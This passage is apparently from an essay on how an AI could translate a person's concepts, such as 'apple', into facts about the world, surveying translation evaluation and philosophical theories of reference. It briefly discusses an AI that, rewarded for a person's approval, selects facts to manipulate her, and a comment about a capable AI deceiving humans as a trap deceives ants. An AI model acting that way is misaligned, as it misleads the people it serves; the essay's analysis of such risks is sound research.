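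No one could take in all the facts about even one apple, so someone has to select which facts to tell her and put them in an order, and the order can matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, who asked people which choices were rational in a well-known gambling puzzle. People disagreed, and when the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some changed their minds.

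Someone could start by telling the diamond's owner that no jeweller could detect the exchange of atoms, or that none of the carbon her grandmother wore is left. Both are true, and she will eventually hear both, but her final view may well depend on which she hears first.

In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a person's whole utility function from her behaviour, one participant suggests that someone who hears convincing moral argument A but not B may end up with different goals from someone who hears B but not A. Another largely agrees, but hopes that the order of arguments alone will very rarely turn something he considers very important into something unimportant, as long as nobody is putting him under pressure that wasn't designed to help him. That may well be true of the things people care about most.

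That condition is hard to guarantee when an AI chooses the facts. An AI that gets a higher score when she approves of its candidate is rewarded for selecting facts that make her approve. To rule out manipulative briefings, one could use a definition suggested by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which an agent manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. But applying this definition requires knowing her reward function, and a method for finding out what she wants can't start with that knowledge.

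"Ask her again when she knows more" leaves most of the procedure unspecified, so it isn't a ready-made measure of success. Some people propose more careful ways to idealise a person's judgement as an answer to the whole problem.

### How well things turn out

Researchers can judge ordinary translation by its results instead of by what people say about it. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), language models play a negotiation game in two groups that use different languages, and a translation system carries messages between them. For comparison, the researchers also run games in which everyone shares a language, games without messages, and games in which players exchange random noise. If players do no better with translated messages than with noise, the translator isn't helping them. This method works because the game's rules define what counts as doing well.

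Nobody has settled what counts as success in the apple example. Suppose an AI brings the shopper an object chosen at random from the scenes where a candidate translation is true. If she wants to eat it, the literal translation gives her something edible in 72 of 90 cases (80%), "real apple" in 77 of 85 (about 91%), and "edible apple" in every case. After the supplier's fraud, the rate for the literal translation drops to 72 in 990 (about 7%).

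If she wants to paint a still life, she needs an object that looks to her like an apple, and the ranking reverses. The literal translation now succeeds every time, since a wax apple will do. "Real apple" succeeds in 80 cases out of 85 (94%), because she won't recognise the five misshapen ones as apples. "Edible apple" does slightly worse, succeeding in 72 out of 77.

So the ranking depends on her purpose, but stating the purpose doesn't settle the ranking. Suppose she says she wants a proper meal. "Proper meal" is another of her personal concepts, and someone has to translate it before checking whether she has had one. On the literal translation, she has had a proper meal if she judges that she has. An outcome that doesn't depend on her concepts, such as how long she lives, would be measurable, but it isn't what she asked for.

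### The general argument

These failures have a common pattern. The argument behind them, in reconstruction, runs as follows:

1. A measure of success compares each candidate with the person's actual judgements, with the judgements she would make under some idealisation, or with facts that don't depend on anyone's judgement.
2. A measure that uses her actual judgements gives the top score to the literal translation.
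3. For "apple", and for most things people want to be true of the world, the literal translation isn't reasonable.
4. A measure that uses idealised judgements can rank the candidates differently under different idealisations, and it doesn't score the choice of idealisation.
5. A measure that uses facts independent of judgement finds the right candidate only if those facts are what the person meant, and someone has to give a reason for thinking so.

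Every measure therefore either ranks the wrong candidate first or depends on a view about what makes a translation adequate. A measure was supposed to provide that view, so no measure is an obvious choice.

Premise 5 also applies to simplicity, which may seem to fall outside premise 1 because it doesn't seem to compare a candidate with anything. The length of a description is a fact independent of the shopper's judgement, so one can ask why the shorter description should be what she meant. A measure can also be mixed, like the count of bits above, which combined length with agreement. Anyone who uses a mixed measure like this has to choose a programming language and decide how much length an exception is worth, and both choices can change which candidate scores best.

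Premise 5 is the easiest to resist, because it requires a reason but doesn't show that no good reason exists. If the way she learned the word "apple" determines what she means by it, then facts about her childhood provide a measure. Peter de Blanc's score for matching the predictions of two models would need a similar defence. A measure may therefore exist, but anyone who proposes one has to defend a philosophical claim and can't present the measure as neutral engineering.

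Armstrong and Mindermann come close to this conclusion about their own problem. They use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and say that a formal definition of the term would probably be enough to solve the problem, because an algorithm could then search for whatever scored best by that definition.

In a discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant assumes that there is a best way to rank possible courses of action, and therefore a utility function worth looking for. Another replies that anyone who tried to rank them would always worry about making a mistake by "a standard that we cannot properly describe". The first accepts that his assumption is normative but maintains that a best way exists in principle, though it may depend on human judgement. If he is right, there is a best translation, even though nobody can yet say what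 makes it best.

### Two languages and no bilingual speakers

Researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail in translation between languages. Most ways of scoring translations depend on someone who knows both languages. *UScore* (Belouadi and Eger, 2022) reports that the vast majority are trained on human scores, assume a reference translation exists, or use texts available in both languages.

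In 2020 Christiano asked how to train a language model to translate between English and Klingon, given plenty of text in each language but no translations and no bilingual speakers. A model trained on both becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has learned enough to translate. But human raters can't tell which of two English translations is better, because they can't read the Klingon original. Having two models argue in front of a judge doesn't obviously help either. If one claims that "qapla" means a great success and the other that it means a minor one, the evidence is spread thinly over many phrases that also need interpreting. Christiano had only a vague hope of a solution.

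Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, looked at a harder version, with sperm whales in place of Klingons. They begin by saying what success would be. Imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale. A translator $f$ is good to the extent that it gives the translations she would give, and its error is

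$$\text{err}(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq f_\star(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a random whale text and $f_\star$ is the mermaid's translator. Where English has no words for something, such as what whales perceive by sonar, the mermaid might just write "(something about echolocation)".

Nobody can consult the mermaid, so in this theory the learner picks the translator whose English output is most plausible overall. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with three Welsh sentences ("bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog") and four English ones ("sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea", which are small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably match. "Siarc" probably matches "sharks", because each is the only word in its language that appears twice in one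 sentence. "Eog" appears alongside "siarc", so it must be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". This produces a roughly correct translation without any knowledge of Welsh.

They turn this into a theorem about networks of facts, in which each sentence reports one link, such as which animal eats which. With high probability, the error of the learned translator is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

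Here $n$ is the number of things that English speakers can talk about, $r$ the number that whales can, $d$ the average number of links per thing in the English network, $\alpha$ the degree to which the two networks agree, and $m$ the number of whale sentences. As $m$ grows, the right-hand term shrinks to zero but the left-hand term stays the same. If three animals form the same pattern of links in several places, the learner can't work out which pattern is which from any amount of text. Dense networks have few such ambiguities, so richer languages are easier to translate. Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed this on small artificial networks, and they stress that their models are not meant to describe real languages accurately.

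The same idea helps with the apple. So far we have only checked each candidate against verdicts about single scenes, but the shopper's concepts are connected, and we can translate many of them together. She believes that apples have pips. If "apple" means "apple, real or wax", that belief is false of the wax ones. She also believes that some apples are rotten, which can't be true if "apple" means "edible apple". Both beliefs are true if it means "real apple". So the connections between concepts can exclude candidates that the scores above could not. They also support treating "fit to eat" as part of her request and not part of the word's meaning.

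However, they don't exclude a scheme that translates *all* of her concepts literally. On that scheme, "some apples are rotten" means that she would judge that some apples are rotten, which is true. Everything she believes is true on this scheme, so it fits at least as well as the sensible one.

The theory also assumes that the mermaid's translator exists and is among those the learner considers. It defines the right translation as whatever the mermaid would write, and proves that a learner can get close to it under certain conditions. This definition is a reasonable starting point for whales, but it doesn't settle which translation is right for the diamond with exchanged atoms, because it is unclear what a mermaid fluent in both the owner's concepts and the full facts would write.

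It is also hard to test a translator when nobody understands both languages. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose translating a conversation segment by segment, then checking how often the English makes more sense in its original order than when shuffled. This should help to catch translators that invent fluent, plausible sentences. They tried the test on invented languages and on human languages with little available text. For the human languages, it correlated highly with standard scores based on reference translations. They could therefore check the test against known translations before relying on it for languages that have none.

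Even when the correct answers are known, a method can seem to have nearly succeeded on one score and failed completely on another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method for translating between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which different AI models represent a text. The method learns without matching pairs, but the researchers had the pairs and used them for testing. In one test, the translated embeddings had an average similarity of 0.80 to the correct ones, against 0.70 for an older method, which looks like a modest gain. But when the task was to find the correct text in a batch of 8,192, the new method ranked it first 99% of the time, while the older method almost never did and ranked it at about 2,774th on average.

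A child could in principle grow up speaking both English and Klingon, and people could then check their translations against hers. They can't check translations into universal concepts this way, because nobody will ever grow up fluent in those concepts.

### What people can do without a measure

Choosing well doesn't always require a complete ranking. Almost everybody rejects a translation of "apple" that includes wax apples, even if they have no view about printed ones. If people are this sure about seven of ten kinds of situation, only eight of the 1,024 candidates are left. They may not need to choose among the eight, because bringing the shopper a sound apple from a tree fits all of them. The difficulty is listing the kinds of situation. A list written fifty years ago would not have included printed apples, and a capable AI may create situations that nobody thought to list.

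Programmers handle a similar difficulty with *unit tests*, small checks that a piece of software has to pass every time someone changes it. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, begins something similar for concepts. Its purpose is to check the mathematics of natural latents, a proposal for picking out concepts by patterns in the world, on more than a few favourite examples. The list contains:

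- the category of balls, and one particular ball called Bluey
- the category of oranges
- an enclosed volume of ideal gas
- dogs in general, and one particular dog called Fido
- monogamy
- consciousness

The author deliberately leaves out verbs, adjectives, relationships such as cause and time, and mathematical concepts, and expects the list to be far too short. A commenter on the post adds unicorns, miracles and the inside of a brick.

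This list of concepts to try can't serve as a set of unit tests, because a unit test needs an expected result and the list gives no expected verdicts on particular cases. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* does have a definite standard, since it tests whether a network's behaviour is consistent with several parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. To test translations, someone would have to add the verdicts. That is easy for a wax orange and harder for Bluey after someone has replaced its cover and then its core. For consciousness, it is hard even to decide which physical facts the description of a case should include.

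The comments give more cases where it is unclear whether a concept applies. One reader proposes "chair", and worries that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposes "honesty" and gives the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. The reader doesn't think the person who set the trap is dishonest, because setting a trap isn't communication, but then wonders why a far more intelligent AI would regard its dealings with humans as communication. A third suggests that "dishonest" implies disapproval, so people hesitate to apply it to deception they consider justified, such as an ambush in war. A test suite for "honesty" would therefore be clear about ordinary lies and least clear about how a much more capable agent should treat people.

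Thought experiments also help because the writer can stipulate the facts, as with the diamond in the SmartVault. The apple scenes above depend on this too, since nobody at a real grocer's could fill in the left-hand column of that table with certainty. Stipulating the facts shows exactly where two candidates differ, but it doesn't determine which of them is right about a case, even when all the facts are known.

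Finally, people do judge methods without a correct answer to check them against. A commenter on the 2024 post gives the example of the Ethics Bowl, a competition in which teams answer questions such as how to settle scientific communities' competing claims to a supply of Roman lead. The judges have no list of right answers, but they can tell that some teams reason better than others.

The post's author replied that people in this position compare a method with their own picture of the truth. They reject an elaborate argument for killing a random man in the street because they are surer that the conclusion is wrong than that the reasoning is right. Few conclusions about the distant future are obviously wrong, so there they compare the AI's forecasting methods with the ones they have learned themselves. The author thinks this could fail if the circumstances in which people learned their methods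 are too unlike the new problem, or if people misjudge which methods would have worked even in familiar circumstances. The author is less certain about this than about anything else in the post.

The general argument also applies to judging methods, since people can approve of a bad method just as they can mistake wax for fruit. But judging methods can still rule out some measures. Agreement with the person gives a perfect score to a translation of "apple" that accepts 910 wax apples, so we can reject agreement as a measure even without knowing the right translation.

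## What philosophers say fixes the reference of a concept

When the shopper takes a wax apple for a real one, she is mistaken only if her thought is about apples rather than everything that looks like one to her. Philosophers call what a word or thought is about its *reference*, and the set of things a general term is true of its *extension*. Choosing between "real apple" and "apple, real or wax" therefore means choosing an extension for her concept. Philosophers have disagreed for more than sixty years about what makes one extension the right one, and some have argued that nothing does.

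### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. Speakers assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view, so the linguist writes down "rabbit". But they would assent in the same circumstances if the word applied to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. It might also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object that consists of all the rabbits there are. In reconstruction, the argument is:

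1. The evidence for what a word means is what its speakers would say in which circumstances.
2. On all these translations, speakers would assent to "Gavagai" in the same circumstances.
3. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a rabbit stage and to some rabbit parts.
4. Questions about number and sameness would help, but only after the linguist has translated the words for "one" and "same", and she can translate those in more than one way too.
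5. Nothing beyond this evidence makes a translation correct.

So nothing makes "rabbit" right and "undetached rabbit part" wrong.

To see how premise 4 works, suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and asks a question she translates as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker says yes. An ear and a tail are different parts, so this answer rules out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai" if she has translated "is the same as" correctly. But the phrase might instead mean "belongs to the same animal as", and then yes would also be the right answer if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part".

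Premise 5 is easier to reject. Quine defended it in a later passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013). He held that whether two expressions mean the same thing has an answer only as far as people's dispositions to speak settle it. He accepted that any practical linguist will write "rabbit", but denied that this choice has an objective basis.

This indeterminacy is mostly harmless for someone who just wants an apple. The translation of "there is an apple on the table" is a set of states of the world, and an undetached apple part is on the table in the same states as an apple is, so bringing about one brings about the other. Quine says that the one-word sentence "Gavagai" has a good translation, "a rabbit is there", even if no word in the language corresponds to "rabbit". Wax apples are more of a problem, because whether they count as apples changes which states are in the set. The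 evidence in premise 1 doesn't exclude them either, since a good wax apple prompts assent as readily as a real one.

### Cats and cherries

In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam developed an argument that applies to every word at once. Let an interpretation $I$ assign a thing to each name and a set of things to each general term. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, a rule that sends each thing in the world to exactly one thing, with nothing left over. Now reinterpret the language by applying $\pi$ to everything that $I$ assigns. For any name $a$ and general term $F$,

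$$I(a) \in I(F) \iff \pi(I(a)) \in \pi[I(F)]$$

so "$a$ is $F$" is true on the new interpretation exactly when it was true on the old one. The same goes for relations such as "is on", and for sentences built up with "not", "and" and "every".

Suppose the world contains only a real apple called Gala, a wax apple called Waxy and a cup called Mug. Let $\pi$ send the real apple to the wax apple, the wax apple to the cup and the cup to the real apple. Under the reinterpretation, "Gala" names the wax apple, and "apple" is true only of the wax apple, so "Gala is an apple" is still true. "Mug" names the real apple, which "apple" no longer covers, so "Mug is an apple" is still false. Every name refers to a different object, but every sentence keeps its truth value.

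In Putnam's best-known version, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in possible worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual reference. In all other worlds, they refer to things that make "a cat is on a mat" false. So the sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. He meant the result to count against *metaphysical realism*, the view that even an ideal theory, which fits every observation, might be false.

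This version can't get anyone the wrong fruit either, because it keeps the set of world states for each whole sentence. But a looser version can. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restates it roughly as follows:

1. Our words refer to whatever makes our total theory, meaning everything we believe, come out true.
2. In almost any world, some assignment of referents makes almost any consistent theory true.
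3. Our total theory is therefore almost certain to be true, whatever the world is like.

Lewis finds the conclusion incredible and rejects premise 1. An assignment that makes her beliefs true in the actual world can still classify non-actual states arbitrarily, including those a helper could bring about.

This limits how much we can learn by translating many of a person's concepts together. In the theory of whale translation, English has a limited number of words, so most ways of shuffling them turn sensible sentences into nonsense. Universal concepts aren't limited in this way, because every set of world states counts as a universal concept. However many beliefs the shopper has about apples, pips and trees, some way of shuffling the universal concepts makes all of them true.

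One reply is that "apple" refers to the things that caused the shopper to learn the word. Putnam answers that this is just more theory, because the reference of "caused" can shift like that of any other word. Lewis thinks this answer confuses two demands. The proposal requires that reference actually follow causes, not that the sentence "reference follows causes" come out true on some interpretation. Under the rules of the debate, a sceptic who keeps asking what the proposal's words refer to can't lose, but Lewis remarks that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". If he is right, the shopper doesn't have to know or believe the rule that determines what she is thinking about. Philosophers have proposed several such rules.

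### Causal history

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in January 1970, Saul Kripke argues against the idea that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually proved it and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the idea were right, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they used Gödel's name. Kripke thinks they would plainly be talking about Gödel and would have a false belief about him.

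He suggests instead that someone first gives a thing its name, by pointing to it or describing it, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. A new speaker refers to the same thing as long as they intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did. This holds even if they know almost nothing about the thing and have forgotten who told them about it.

Kripke treats words for kinds of things in a similar way. He argues that if gold turned out to be blue, and had only looked yellow because of an optical illusion near the mines, newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, has many of the features by which people first recognised gold, but it is not a kind of gold. He also says that an animal that looks exactly like a tiger but turns out to be a reptile is not a tiger.

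This helps explain where the literal translation goes wrong. People can use a description to fix what a word refers to without making the description part of what it takes to be that thing. Kripke's example is Neptune. He supposes that the astronomer Le Verrier named it before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, it would not have disturbed those orbits, but it would still have been Neptune. Similarly, the shopper may use the look of an apple to pick out the kind of thing she means, though an apple can lack that look and a piece of wax can have it.

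Putnam argues in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that meanings "just ain't in the head", because two people can be exactly alike in their minds and still refer to different things. He describes a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H₂O. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ.

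His explanation is that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover anything that is the same liquid as what is in the glass. They also assume that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what their community calls water. If the liquid turns out to be gin, they don't want the definition to stand. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work, so people can use the word for centuries without knowing exactly what it covers.

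If Putnam is right, a personal concept doesn't determine its translation. Oscar and his double respond to the same perceptions with the same verdicts, so they share the function $c$, but the right $T$ is different for each of them. A translator with a complete record of what is in the shopper's head would still have to find out what the people who taught her the word "apple" used it to refer to.

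On this account, wax apples aren't apples, even if she can't tell the difference, because most of the things her community has called apples were fruit. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings rely on someone else to test for gold, and most want the ring to be gold and not just look it. Even a child who had only ever seen wax apples could use "apple" to refer to the fruit if she meant to use the word as other people do.

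The main difficulty, called the *qua problem* after the Latin word for "as", is that pointing at something doesn't settle what the speaker is picking it out as. Someone who points to an apple also points to a fruit, a Gala, something red and something that costs fifty pence. Peter Geach thought that the speaker has to add a general term, as in "that man", to make clear that they don't mean his nose or a brief stage of his life. Kripke takes no position on this, but notes that the added term may be false, as when someone names "those men" and they are really angels. He also notes that few people learn a name by having its bearer pointed out to them.

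Putnam's phrase "same liquid" partly answers the question, because it specifies the respect in which other samples have to match. But with apples, someone still has to choose that respect. Almost any choice excludes wax apples, but whether a printed apple counts depends on the choice, because it matches the samples in structure and differs from them in origin.

Not every causal chain from a name back to a person makes the name refer to that person, either. Kripke observes that a chain may lead from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, though children who use the name probably aren't talking about him. He says he is offering a better picture, not a complete theory.

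### Horses and cows on dark nights

A simpler causal theory leaves out history and holds that a concept refers to whatever causes people to apply it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that this leaves no room for mistakes. Horses cause people to think "horse", but so do cows on dark nights. "Horse" would therefore mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and anyone who took such a cow for a horse would be right. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement with "or". In the shopper's case, the theory implies that "apple" means "apple, real or wax", and each further cause of error brings that meaning closer to the literal translation.

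The problem also arises without false beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" causes a listener to think of dogs, but "dog" doesn't refer to questions about Fido.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor published his solution, *asymmetric dependence*, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. In this account, cows make people think "horse" only because horses do. If horses stopped having this effect, cows would stop too, but if cows stopped, horses would still have it. A concept refers to the cause that all the others depend on and that does not depend on them.

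Wax apples fit this pattern. They would not fool the shopper if she no longer recognised real apples, but she would still recognise real apples if she learned to spot wax ones, so her concept refers to real apples.

However, real and wax apples both affect her through the way they look. If that look no longer made her think "apple", neither kind would make her think it, at least from across the room. Both therefore seem to depend on the look, and her concept seems to refer to that look. Fodor answered that no single appearance plays this role. She can also recognise an apple by its smell, its crunch or the label on a crate, and if one of these failed she would still have the others.

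This answer works only if the whole mixed collection of appearances can't count as one cause. That condition matters because the collection is very close to what defines the literal translation. Besides asymmetric dependence, Fodor needs an assumption about which properties of a thing do the causing, and *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* argues that this assumption faces a problem of its own.

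### Biological function

*Teleological* theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions like the heart's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is only to pump, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. These theories allow for mistakes, since a heart that fails to pump still has that function.

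David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates one version with monkeys that respond to a signal. Following Ruth Millikan, it distinguishes the *producer* of a signal, here the monkey that calls, from its *consumer*, the monkey that hears the call and responds. The consumer's response determines what the call means. If the hearers run up a tree, and this helps them survive only when a leopard is nearby, the call means that there is a leopard.

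Frogs are a harder case. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Its brain state might be about flies, about food, or about small dark moving things, and all three fit the history in which the frog's ancestors survived. For Millikan, the content depends on what the systems that use the state need, so the state is about food and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to. On her account, the state is about something small, dark and moving, so the pellet fits.

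The two versions give opposite results for wax apples. If the consumer of the shopper's apple concept is whatever guides her eating, applying the concept to a wax apple is a mistake, because she can't digest wax. But then applying it to a rotten apple is also a mistake, and applying it to a pear may not be. If the concept refers to what her visual system responds to, applying it to a good wax apple is correct, which brings us back close to the literal translation. Neander designed her account for simple perceptual states, so she could deny that it extends to a concept as complicated as "apple". She would then need another account for that concept, which draws on taste, memory and what other people say.

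PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* calls this indeterminacy the main objection to the approach, and notes that the leading proponents answer it differently. The problem is worse for human concepts, because people use the same concept when they eat, paint, trade and tell stories, and these uses don't all serve one need.

Another objection, the Swampman case, puts many philosophers off teleological theories. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This Swampman has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so none of his states has a function. Teleological theories therefore imply that he isn't thinking about anything, though he talks exactly as Davidson would. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's naturalistic colleagues, in which this objection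 was their main reason for not accepting such theories. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* borrows Shylock's line about laughing when tickled to express the intuition that Swampman does think.

Millikan, Neander and Papineau have replied that their theories are about how representation works in real organisms, so an imaginary creature doesn't test them. This reply seems fair for an ordinary shopper, who has both an evolutionary history and a history of learning. The frog's pellet is a more serious problem for her, because it shows that one real history supports several functions.

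### Natural properties

Lewis's own proposal concerns the things people refer to, not the people or their histories. Most sets of things are arbitrary jumbles, but a few correspond to real similarities in the world. Lewis calls these few *eligible* to be referents, and says that eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and green things are less eligible than either. Grue things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, are less eligible still. All of these rank far above the countless classes that are complete jumbles. Single objects also vary in eligibility. Lewis's example is the sum of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He calls it a mess, less eligible than some other referents but still eligible, and points out that he has just referred to it.

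According to David Lewis, the correct interpretation of someone's words strikes the best balance between making their total theory true and giving their words eligible referents. Many readers attribute a simpler rule to him, that a general term means the most natural property that mostly fits how people use it. Weatherson (2013) argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that this reading is wrong.

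There is a good case for "real apple" under either rule. Apples resemble each other in many ways that have nothing to do with the shopper, while apples and wax apples have little in common except how they look to people. The concept "whatever she would judge to be an apple" is even less natural, since its definition would have to include the workings of her brain. So the gain in naturalness can outweigh the ten scenes in which she mistakes wax for fruit. It is unclear whether it also outweighs 910 such scenes, after the supplier's fraud. Lewis admits that the terms of the trade-off are vague.

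Lewis's rule also depends on what counts as natural. For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass, charge and the "colour" of quarks. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another property to these, the less natural it is. But "roundish, and reflects light of these wavelengths", which also covers wax apples, may well be easier to define in terms of physics than "fruit of an apple tree", which requires an account of trees, flowers and species. The rule could therefore favour the wrong candidate.

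He would presumably reply that the balance has to take in everything she believes, including that apples grow on trees. That helps, but naturalness then contributes less than it was supposed to. A second reply is to change the ranking. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) considers three responses: macronaturalism, comparative naturalism and parochial eligibility. One could, for example, count large-scale kinds such as species as natural in their own right, or rank properties by how simply a particular community can express them. But a community that had always printed its fruit might then have a different ranking from the shopper's, and we would have to explain why hers is the right one.

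Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, report that some philosophers regard all talk of more and less natural properties as a serious mistake. Others keep the idea that some properties are more natural than others but drop its foundation, the perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015), for example, looks for versions of Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, that do without them. A mathematical account of natural concepts, if one could be made to work, would also rank concepts by naturalness.

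Naturalness does little to rule out Quine's alternative translations of "rabbit", such as "rabbit stage" and "undetached rabbit part". Lewis says in a footnote that these candidates seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Failing to rule them out matters less because each sentence is still true in the same set of world states under those translations.

### Charity

Davidson, the man Swampman duplicates, started with someone trying to understand a stranger. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe the difficulty as circular, because the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to understand their sentences, but can't work out those beliefs without knowing what the sentences mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, and then work out the meanings.

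The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the *principle of charity* into two parts, coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are reasonably consistent. Under correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker responds to the same features of their shared surroundings as the interpreter would, and mostly believes true things about them. Quine had already used a similar maxim, that if someone seems to say something absurd enough, a bad translation is a more likely explanation than the person's silliness.

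In its crudest form, the principle is to interpret the shopper so that as many of her beliefs as possible are true. Applied to her verdicts, this means scoring each translation by how often it agrees with them, so the literal translation ranks first again and wax apples count as apples.

A more careful interpreter asks which mistakes are easy to understand. Anyone in the shopper's position would have taken the wax for fruit, so it is easy to suppose that she did. It would be much stranger if she were wrong about whether apples have pips. The interpreter also assumes that she is talking about the objects on the counter, which both of them can see, and not about her own judgements. The interpreter therefore concludes that what she means by "apple" excludes wax apples, and that her ten mistakes about them are ordinary ones.

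But the result now depends on what the interpreter finds easy to understand. Suppose a man hears creaks at night and says that there is a ghost in the attic. If "ghost" means "draught", most of what he says about where the ghost is will be true. If it means the spirit of a dead person, an interpreter who doesn't believe in spirits has to count all of it as false. An interpreter who does believe in spirits can count it as true with that meaning, and has no reason to consider "draught". Quine's phrase "past a certain point" allows the sceptical interpreter to conclude that the man is wrong about ghosts, but it doesn't specify where that point is.

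Defenders of charity, including Davidson, often say that it isn't optional, because nobody could understand anyone else without assuming a good deal of agreement. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) defends this view, drawing on the philosopher Stanley Cavell. Even if they are right, two interpreters who both assume agreement may reach different translations, especially where they disagree with each other about the world.

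### What an accepted theory would settle

Suppose philosophers came to agree on one of these accounts. What it settled would depend on which one they chose, as three doubtful apples show:

| What fixes the reference of "apple" | Wax apple | Printed apple | Apple that is rotten inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | No | Depends which likeness counts | Yes |
| Asymmetric dependence | No, if looks are not a single cause | Unclear | Yes |
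| Function, judged by what an eater needs | No | Yes | No |
| Function, judged by what her eyes respond to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalness | No, on a suitable ranking | Probably | Yes |
| Charity | No, if the mistake is easy to understand | Depends on the interpreter | Yes |

The broad agreement about wax apples is weaker evidence than it looks, because philosophers test theories of reference against judgements about cases. Kripke, for example, asks what newspapers would say if gold turned out to be blue. If a theory implied that fool's gold is gold, most philosophers would count that against the theory. So the theories exclude wax apples partly because people were already sure that wax apples aren't apples. The theories would be more useful for printed apples, where people are unsure, but there they disagree or give no clear answer.

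An accepted theory might also imply that some concepts have no single right translation. Lewis mentions Isaac Newton's word "mass", which on one analysis refers equally well to two different quantities in later physics. He accepts this moderate indeterminacy and objects only to the radical kind. The shopper's "apple" could likewise have two equally good translations, only one of which includes printed apples.

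A person may also want something other than what their word refers to. In almost every row of the table, the rotten apple counts as an apple, but a hungry shopper still doesn't want it. Or suppose a thirsty traveller from Earth arrives on Twin Earth and asks for water. On Putnam's account there isn't any, since the lakes contain XYZ. But XYZ tastes the same and quenches thirst, and a host who turned her away because of its chemical formula would have misunderstood her request. If she then asked for a gold ring for her husband, and Twin Earth had only a metal that looked like gold, the host would be right to tell her that there was none. "Water" and "gold" both refer to whatever shares the hidden nature of the samples on Earth, but she cares about that hidden nature only when she asks for the ring.

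## Natural latents: concepts marked out by patterns in the world

Suppose a factory worker has to sort a bin of objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". Almost all the bleggs are blue, furry and egg-shaped, and almost all the rubes are smooth red cubes. A few are odd, such as a purple blegg and a furry rube, but the job still makes sense because the objects form two clusters. If the objects instead formed a single cluster, with colours, shapes and textures that varied gradually, the worker could still pick some shade of purple as a cut-off. But the choice would be arbitrary, and knowing which side of it an object fell on would reveal little about its other properties.

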